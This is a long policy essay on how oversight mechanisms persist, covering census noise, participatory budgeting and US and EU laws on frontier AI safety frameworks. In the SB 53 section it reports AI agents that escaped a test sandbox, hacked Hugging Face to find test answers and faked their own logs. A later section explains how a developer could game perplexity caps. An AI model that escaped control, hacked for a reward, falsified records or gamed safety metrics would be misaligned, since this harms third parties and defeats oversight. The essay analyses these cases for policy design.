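| North Bend | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| South Bend | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Published total | 32 | 13 | |

These four totals aren't enough to work out any company's staff. But suppose the Bureau also publishes a total of 20 for the county's two publicly owned companies, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company. Anyone can then add 17 and 20, which counts the brewery twice and each bottling company once. Subtracting the 13 bottling workers leaves 24, which is twice the brewery's staff, so the brewery employs exactly 12 people. The Bureau could prevent this by withholding the fifth total, but it would have to look for similar combinations across everything it publishes.

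The Bureau's leaders insist that their duty of confidentiality hasn't changed. If they keep the same protection and can't use noise, they have to publish less. Hawes told the conference that consequences were "unavoidable". The smallest places are likely to lose the most. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), a briefing by an association of data users, notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 residents each. Figures for such counties may become too broad to use, even though one of the main complaints about noise was that it distorted local data.

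Some critics of the 2020 method also object to its replacement. APDU reports that they have "expressed deep concerns" about losing information on their communities. IPUMS, the data centre founded by Steven Ruggles, signed a September letter that blamed the order for delaying census data. Ruggles had led the first task force against differential privacy, and he may still object to the 2020 method. A researcher can consistently think both that the Bureau added too much noise and that a total ban is worse, especially since the ban includes swapping, which several critics had used as their standard of comparison.

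### Effects by December 2026

The first major disruption was to the American Community Survey, which asks a sample of households about income, education, housing and other matters every year and is the only source of local estimates for most of its topics. On 4 August the Bureau announced an indefinite delay to the survey's 2025 results. In the letter that IPUMS signed, The Census Project (2026) attributed the delay directly to the order. Associations of counties, home builders and paediatricians also signed it.

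The results, which normally come out in September, were several weeks late. The Census Bureau (2026) scheduled them for 29 October and issued its *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026) press kit that day. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was aiming to release the next five-year estimates, which cover smaller places, in January 2027. It is unclear whether the order affected that date.

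| Statistics | What happens under the order |
|---|---|
| American Community Survey | Gradual change, with the first fully compliant five-year file in 2029 |
| 2030 census | Demonstration files in mid-to-late 2027, decisions in 2028 |
| County Business Patterns, on local firms | The Bureau is looking for a replacement for noise |
| Quarterly Financial Report, on company finances | Returns to suppression |
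| Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics, on jobs and workers | Noise continues until states change their data agreements |
| 2020 census and other published data | No change |

The last two rows show the limits of the order. The Bureau's jobs data come from state unemployment insurance records, and about a dozen of its agreements with states require noise. OnTheMap, the commuting tool that made the first practical use of differential privacy, is part of the jobs data programme, so it can keep its noise for now, even though the Bureau has had to drop noise from its plans for the national census.

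The order may also affect which questions the Bureau asks. A draft rule for the 2030 census would remove the questions on race and ethnicity from the main form, according to Georgetown CCF's *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). The order was meant to give the public more accurate data, but APDU says it has served as a justification for dropping demographic questions.

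A later Commerce Secretary could revoke the order as quickly as Lutnick issued it, but rebuilding the noise system would take longer. The next presidential term starts in January 2029. The Bureau plans to have made its main decisions by then, and the census will be little more than a year away.

### Porto Alegre suspends its participatory budget

Participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre survived the first change of governing party. The Workers' Party lost the 2004 mayoral election to José Fogaça, who had promised to keep the process. Meetings continued under Fogaça and his successor, but the city government treated the process as much less important than before, and projects residents had chosen went unbuilt. Nelson Marchezan Júnior, a centre-right mayor who took office in 2017 during a financial crisis, suspended the process.

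Porto Alegre had never written its participatory budgeting process into a detailed municipal law, partly because supporters wanted participants to be free to change the rules each year. The annual cycle depended on the mayor's staff to organise the meetings and on the mayor to spend money as residents asked. When an unwilling mayor did neither, the cycle stopped without the city council having to repeal anything.

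Marchezan lost the 2020 election, and the next mayor, Sebastião Melo, restarted the meetings. The revival shows that enough people still valued the process, or at least its name, for a mayor from outside the Workers' Party to bring it back. But residents no longer control all new investment, as they did when the administration worked around their decisions. The revived process counts as working adoption only if residents can again change what the city builds.

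Other Brazilian cities also dropped participatory budgeting, and not only because the Workers' Party lost office. By 2004, all of the party's governments in large cities had adopted it, but in the next term only 73% of the cities it governed with more than 50,000 people had it. The two figures cover different sizes of city, so the fall doesn't measure abandonment exactly, but it shows that even the party most committed to the process no longer used it everywhere.

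These totals can't show how often a new mayor ended the process. Suppose 100 cities have participatory budgeting before an election, 30 drop it afterwards and 20 others adopt it. The total falls by only 10%, although 30% of the original cities gave it up. A study of abandonment would need to follow the same cities through each election and compare those where the mayor's party lost with those where it stayed in power. It would also need to separate cities that cancelled the meetings from those that held them but ignored the results.

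### Why most adopted policies last

The best systematic evidence suggests that adoption is more durable than the cases of Washington and Porto Alegre imply. *Persistence in Policy* (2023), by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, traces more than 800 US state policies that were put to close referendums since 1900.

Freitas-Groff compared measures that barely passed with measures that barely failed, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. Counting how many adopted policies survived would be misleading, because popular policies are more likely both to pass and to last. A proposal with 50.2% of the vote probably has about as much public support as one with 49.8%, but only the first becomes law. If the two groups still differ decades later, the vote's outcome is the likely cause, rather than a difference in popularity.

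Passing a referendum made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in laws passed by Congress and state legislatures, and in referendums abroad. His evidence suggests that this is mainly because people move on to other issues after a vote, so few work to repeal a policy that passed or revive one that failed.

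The estimate is consistent with many removals. Suppose 80% of the measures that narrowly passed are in force 20 years later, compared with 38% of those that narrowly failed. The effect is 42 percentage points, but one in five of the measures that passed is no longer in force. Two removals can't refute an average effect of this kind, especially when they drew attention because they were removals.

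Most of the policies in the study had been through a public vote or a legislature, and their opponents usually needed another vote to remove them. By contrast, the Census Bureau's executives chose differential privacy, and a secretary above them banned it. Participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre depended on successive mayors. Neither mechanism could benefit much from fading attention, because each census renews the argument over seats and districts, and each annual budget requires the mayor to give up control of some money. An opponent in office can end such a mechanism by refusing to continue it.

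The parts of American census law that Congress passed have lasted much longer. The rule against publishing identifiable data dates from 1929, and DAO 216-26 explicitly yields to any conflicting statute.

### What might protect a mechanism

The best-supported protection is a binding rule that an opponent can't change alone. Freitas-Groff's results support this for laws in general, and the Bureau's jobs data give a direct comparison. The same order applied to the same agency and the same kind of method, but noise survived where states had written it into their agreements. States can also enforce their terms to some extent, because they supply the data voluntarily. The jobs data are only one case, and the protection will last only until the states agree to new terms.

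Title 13 protects confidentiality but leaves the method open, so Commerce could ban noise without asking Congress to change the law. But if Congress had written a specific method into the statute, such as swapping in 1990, the Bureau might have had to keep using it even after its own attack showed how little swapping protected people. A better law might set a standard for confidentiality and require the agency to publish tests and take comments before it changes methods. This design is untested, but it would probably have slowed the 2026 order. A legislature can also replace a law, as Colorado's did with its AI Act before the Act took effect.

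Having many users who would lose from a mechanism's removal protects it less than one might expect. The Census Project represents more than 800 organisations, and the Bureau published the delayed survey results within two months of the group's letter. There is no evidence that the letter caused the release, and the order remained in force. Many of these users had disliked the noise because it made their own figures worse while protecting other people from a risk the users couldn't see. They depended on the statistics rather than on the method used to protect them. The Bureau might have gained firmer allies among privacy experts if it had released the noisy counts they asked for before 2021, but that is a guess.

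Low upkeep costs help a mechanism survive neglect, as the American cities that kept rewording their existing letters showed, but there is little reason to think they stop a determined opponent. The Bureau already had a working noise system, and Commerce ordered staff to spend time and money replacing it. Low costs may matter more when a mayor or minister is indifferent and looking for savings. Porto Alegre's process was vulnerable to such a leader because it required staff for the meetings and money for the projects.

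Support from more than one party probably helps a mechanism survive, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial. Participatory budgeting continued in Porto Alegre for 12 years after the Workers' Party lost power, under mayors who had accepted it. Both Republican-led and Democratic-led states have laws requiring risk-limiting audits, so neither party can easily treat them as the other's project. These requirements may also have lasted because they are written into statute, or because audits usually confirm that the winner won. By 2025, one party was targeting the noise added to census data, even though the Census Bureau had chosen that method under the party's own president.

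The designers of a mechanism can find out who could stop it and how, even though they can't control who wins the next election. If one official can end it by signing an order or not scheduling a meeting, its supporters should try to get that power shared while the people in office still agree with them.

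## How AI companies' safety policies became law

Developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, wrote their own safety policies before any law required them. At first, each company could easily drop its policy. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require these policies, which the industry calls frontier safety frameworks. The laws require much of what the leading companies were already doing and mostly leave out the measures that companies had opposed.

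### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. It published the first one in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The 2025 version concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. For hacking, it works roughly like this:

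1. OpenAI defines two levels of ability. A model is at the "High" level if, for example, it could carry out a whole cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is at the "Critical" level if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
2. Staff measure the model's ability with automated tests and, where necessary, closer study by experts.
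3. A High model needs safeguards before release, such as filters that block requests for help with attacks, and security to stop anyone from stealing the model. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too.
4. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide.
5. If a model reaches Critical before OpenAI has worked out which safeguards would be enough, the company is supposed to halt further development.

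Under OpenAI's safety policy, a bad test result can delay a release. This is an important constraint, but OpenAI writes the policy and can amend it. It also chooses the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the safeguards and decides whether to release the model.

Companies do sometimes hold back models without a law requiring it. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricted a model called Mythos to a small group of vetted organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. Another company might have released the model, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, notes that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to restrict it.

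### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, at an international summit in Seoul, other AI companies promised to write their own. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which twenty companies have signed, each company agreed to assess its models, decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and publish a framework before the next summit in February 2025. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

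The commitments were easy to sign and carried no penalties, so companies could adopt them in name only. CSIS cites one tracker that gave Anthropic a B– for keeping the commitments and the other leading developers a C or worse. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave its best performer 34%. These grades reflect each group's own standards and don't show how many promises a company broke, but they give little reason to think that publishing a framework was enough to ensure real adoption.

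### A veto in California and lighter laws afterwards

California's legislature tried to go much further in 2024 by passing SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and at least $100 million of computing. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, keep the ability to shut it down completely, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The text on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation, also required a yearly independent audit from January 2026. The bill would also have imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power.

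Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that eight of the state's members of Congress had told Newsom the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", and that OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill.

Newsom then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving others the means to check those practices. Wiener used this advice to expand a smaller bill, SB 53, as he explained in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

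SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. An analysis by the California State Assembly summarises the central duty as a requirement to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Because compliance is required, a company that breaks its own policy now breaks the law and can face a fine of up to $1 million. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who report serious dangers. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office describes the requirements as largely about public reporting.

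New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same basic design. An early version of RAISE would have barred companies from releasing models that posed too high a risk. Legislators removed that ban, and the final text covers the same companies as SB 53.

The European Union developed its own rules over the same period. Its AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements.

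| Rules | Outside evaluation | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Required under the code, with two exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Optional, but companies must disclose whether they used it | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
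| New York's RAISE Act | Optional, with the same disclosure | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Signed in December 2025, in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Required | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Enacted in 2026 |

The European rules cover more models because their strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶ and about 15 between the two thresholds. These are outside estimates, so the true numbers may be higher. The EU rules also cover more kinds of harm. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, while in Europe a single death or a serious cybersecurity breach is a reportable incident.

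### Third-party evaluation, removed and restored

A framework that a company writes and checks itself needs an outside check, and legislators have repeatedly proposed one. Third-party evaluation can mean testing what a model can do or auditing whether the company followed its framework. A company could pass one and fail the other, for example if its model proved harmless but staff had skipped half the promised tests.

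SB 1047 would have required yearly audits, but it was vetoed. SB 53 had no audit requirement until Wiener's amendments of July 2025 added one, to start in 2030. Legislators then removed it to meet opponents' concerns. The first version of RAISE also required an outside audit, but New York's legislators removed the requirement because of fierce opposition. SB 53 and RAISE now require companies only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

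In Europe, companies complained that the Code of Practice went beyond the AI Act by requiring outside evaluation. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the code's working group on reducing technical risks, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final code kept the requirement but added exceptions for companies whose model is similar to one already considered safe and for companies that can't find qualified evaluators. The second exception could excuse many companies while there are few evaluators.

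Illinois kept the requirement. SB 315 also requires evaluators to report any failure to comply, and they can face penalties themselves. CSIS worries that this will discourage independent researchers from doing the work. The concern is reasonable in such a small field, but a legal duty to report problems also puts evaluators in a better position to resist clients who want those problems left out.

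California has since begun to establish the AI auditing profession that its earlier bills relied on. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. *AB 1405* (2025), an early analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, describes a bill that would enrol auditors with a state agency and set minimum standards for their work. Newsom signed both bills in 2026 and ordered agencies to implement them faster. The laws determine who can act as an auditor, but in November the state's own experts were still recommending that California make independent oversight compulsory. Virginia and Connecticut have also passed laws on verification organisations.

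### Did company practice prepare the law or limit it?

CSIS concludes that the most demanding bills failed, while more modest bills that matched company practice became law. This accurately describes events up to June 2026, with Illinois as a partial exception, but it does not explain what part the companies' policies played.

The companies' voluntary policies may have made legislation easier. By 2025 the leading companies already had frameworks, staff to run the tests and some experience of publishing results, so a legislature could require all this without having to invent it. SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, which would have been very difficult if every company had started from nothing. The laws also added to the voluntary system by making companies follow their published policies and report some incidents.

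Alternatively, company practice may have limited how strong the law could be. Legislators wrote stronger provisions into bills but removed them when companies objected. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened SB 53. CSIS also suggests a "lock-in effect", in which the final version of SB 53 became the benchmark and the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it.

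For 2024 and 2025, the history of the bills better supports the second explanation, because the deleted provisions would be hard to explain if companies had only prepared the way. But Illinois shows that the limit could move. Its legislature approved mandatory outside evaluation by June 2026, before the public knew about the OpenAI hacking incident that later changed the debate in California. In July Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised the result. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) listed independent audits among the core elements that states should adopt, although OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, which would have required them. Lehane wrote this after Illinois had acted, so it is unclear whether OpenAI helped move the limit or accepted a change it could no longer prevent.

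The sample is also very small. SB 1047 failed because one governor vetoed it, and another governor might have signed it. Many of the same people worked on several of these rules, which could make the rules similar even without lobbying. Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 before working on the EU code, and Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on both the code and the report that Newsom commissioned.

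### Changing the policy to drop a promise

SB 53 requires a company to follow its safety framework but lets the company write it. Critics can therefore object that a company can drop an inconvenient promise just by publishing a new framework without it.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels, according to a 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety (cited in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). OpenAI's 2025 policy rewrite lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's February 2026 revision dropped its commitment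 to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months by then and didn't prevent this kind of change.

Anthropic's argument is serious because a pause by one company might achieve little. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause. A rule that applied to all of them would remove that excuse.

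Supporters of SB 53 can reply that the law at least lets the public see when a company weakens its safety framework. A company that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework. Under the voluntary system, it could have ignored its policy without telling anyone. Companies also sometimes have good reasons to revise their frameworks, such as when models become too capable for an old test to measure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

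This is a good reason to let companies revise their policies, but it doesn't do much to justify letting them remove any promise they like. The 30 days allowed for publishing a change also appear to let a company drop a safeguard and release a model before the public knows. For example, a company whose policy requires two outside tests before a release could delete that requirement on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the new policy on 30 March, when it would be too late for the public to object.

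A minimum standard that companies can't rewrite would answer the objection better. The EU's AI Act sets a general one, so a developer that weakens its framework must still assess and reduce risks.

### OpenAI's agents test SB 53

In July 2026 OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking ability, with the filters that normally block attacks switched off. The test environment could reach the internet only through a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. They had inferred that it might be storing the answers to their test. The research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that about 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack and that agents had faked parts of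 their own activity logs.

California's law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report any of this, according to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. At a hearing on 10 August, the office's Jonathan Snow said the attack "did not meet the threshold". Most of the law's categories of critical incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. Another covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk, and it excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to produce. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That is debatable for the faked logs, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception, but the state did not treat the logs as reportable either.

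Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Companies first judge for themselves whether an incident is serious enough to report, much as employers decide whether New York City's Local Law 144 covers their hiring software. A lack of reports could therefore mean that nothing serious has happened or that companies are interpreting the definition of a reportable incident narrowly.

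The public learned about the attack from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the investigators OpenAI let in. But OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. Mission Local quotes Wiener as saying that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He had a stake in that claim because he wrote the bill and was running for Congress. Nobody can know whether the bill's audits would have found the flaw in time, but an auditor with a legal right of access would not have had to accept OpenAI's limits on the investigation.

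*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence about AI risks to improve later laws. By that standard, the law failed its most important test so far, because the evidence came from voluntary disclosures. The report itself says that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Several of its contributors now work for Anthropic, OpenAI or the state's emergency office, another sign of how few people write and carry out these rules.

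California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards while assuring the public that it had them under control. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed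 technical and independent reports.

If Bonta wins, companies could be liable for misleading safety promises even where no AI law covers the incident. That would make published policies more valuable to the public, but it would also give companies a reason to promise less.

### European powers and federal resistance

European regulators have stronger powers than California's. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

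The US government has mostly tried to limit state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on them but dropped it. That December President Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state laws. In June House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a bipartisan draft that would turn the core duties of the state laws into federal ones and block state laws on AI development for three years.

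A federal version of SB 53 would extend its duties to companies across the country and keep them in force even if a state later repealed its own law. But if Congress enacted only the duties the states have in common, the three-year block could remove Illinois's evaluations and prevent California from adding its own. OpenAI favours a national standard and warns that a patchwork of state laws would divert money from safety. The strength of that argument depends on what the standard requires, since even a weak standard would cost companies less to follow than several good state laws.

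Anthropic's Mythos model briefly pushed the White House toward regulation. After Anthropic restricted the model, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a possible order to make sure that companies released such models only "after they've been proven safe". The order issued in June instead lets companies voluntarily give the government access to their models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

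Federal testers can use classified information and have expertise that a state would struggle to match, so their results may be better than those of most outside evaluators. But a company can decline to take part. The government has other powers over models it considers dangerous. On 12 June it used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable, but this did not create a general duty to test them.

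### California's recommendations of November 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, Newsom returned to ideas he had rejected two years earlier. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes a September order that revived parts of SB 1047, including the shutdown requirement, known as a "kill switch". A panel of four experts then advised the state on a set of recommendations, which it published on 18 November. The table draws on the announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), and on the Lost Coast Outpost's fuller account, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

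| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force) | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety standards | The developer | The developer | The state sets a minimum |
| Independent checks | Yearly audit | Optional | Required during training, development and deployment |
| Time to report a critical incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut models down | No requirement | Developers must show that they can, and the state can order it |

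The recommendations are stricter than the vetoed bill in several ways. They would also let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Public incidents seem to have changed Newsom's position more than two years of reports and hearings did, though he was also widely expected to run for president and presented the plan as a contrast with Trump.

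State-set minimum standards would address the objection that companies can rewrite their promises. The proposals for auditors address another weakness, that a company can stop hiring an auditor who finds too much. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. Under the recommendations, California would license auditors and revoke the licences of any that lost their independence. The state would also consider assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose them. This would probably do more for independence than a registry alone, but the state would need staff who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

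Lehane argued in July that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who have more resources and access to secret information. That is a good reason for California to use federal results where they exist, but not to go without its own requirement while federal testing remains voluntary.

Officials can't use their power to order a shutdown against an attack they don't know about. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and ended it by itself. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the attorney general's complaint, and OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later. Even a 48-hour reporting deadline would not have helped if it ran from when OpenAI found out. A shutdown order would be useful mainly in a longer emergency, or against a company that knew about the danger and refused to act. For a fast attack, monitoring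 inside the company matters more, so auditors should test whether it works.

None of the recommendations has legal force yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Washenko (2026) reported on the Assure Act in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* on 7 December, the first day legislators could propose new bills. The act would put outside auditors in the major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

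## Applying the same steps to oversight proposals that are still prototypes

The outside auditors that California's new bill would place in AI companies would need methods for judging a model. Researchers and companies have proposed limits on how well a model may predict text, monitors that turn a model's internal activity into words, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Offshore oil platforms have needed safety cases since the 1990s, and Anthropic already runs some internal monitors. But all three are still prototypes as checks on AI companies, because no outside institution relies on them to stop a company from doing anything.

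The older mechanisms suggest six questions to ask about each proposal:

- Which existing duty does it serve?
- What can anyone check it against?
- Who sets its parameter, the number that makes it strict or lax?
- Who bears the cost?
- Who could remove it?
- What would nominal adoption look like?

### Limiting how well a model predicts text

Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that AI developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

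Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing and code. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. Perplexity measures only the pretrained model. Testers take text that the model hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each word that came next. Here are made-up figures for two models reading "She put the kettle on", starting after the first word.

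| Next word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| put | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| the | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| kettle | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| on | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Log-perplexity | 1.39 | 1.04 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 2.8 |

For *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*,

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*) ÷ *n*,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. Model A is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A lower score is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

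According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

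Companies can't yet compare their scores, because each tests on different text and splits it into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, so that the log probabilities of its tokens add up to −90 for both. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, dividing 90 by the number of tokens gives scores of 0.90 and 1.13. An outside body could fix this by testing every model on the same private text and dividing by the number of characters instead.

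### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He thanked OpenAI for its data, published Anthropic's own curve and described three drawbacks of basing a limit on perplexity.

Most importantly, perplexity misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of a general capability index, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

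| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI and calculated these capability scores itself, but outside evidence supports Kaplan's point. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, later ones scored higher on the capability index, by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. About half of that progress (6.9 ÷ 13.3 = 52%, 95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) could therefore have continued under a limit. The real share might be larger, since a limit would give companies a reason to work more on reinforcement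 learning.

However, Kaplan's examples are from 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI was making little progress in pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the company's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the scores have fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as they did before. A limit would probably slow developers more now than it would have then.

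Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make their scores look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never produces the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite no matter how capable it is, though an auditor would notice this trick immediately.

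A subtler trick would be to train a model to assign 10% of the probability in every prediction to nonsense, then filter out the nonsense whenever someone uses the model. Each correct word would get 0.9 times its former probability, which raises log-perplexity by −ln 0.9, or 0.105. A model at 0.76 would then score about 0.87, most of the way back to GPT-4's score, but would be just as useful with the filter on. To catch this, auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether hidden ability came back.

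A limit that covers only pretraining could push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce behaviour that developers didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

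Larsen and colleagues add that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit stopped companies from using them. If the limit ended or one company broke it, progress could jump. At the 2026 pace, six months of unused discoveries would add about 0.08, or half the distance between GPT-4 and the model that produced the new mathematics. They still support the proposal because it would provide more time and others could extend it later.

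Kaplan's figures seem a good reason not to rely on perplexity alone, but they don't show that it would be useless alongside other limits. Kaplan also wants to measure a model's ability after all its training, how well it can evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about, but harder to measure precisely. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

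### Reading a model's internal activity

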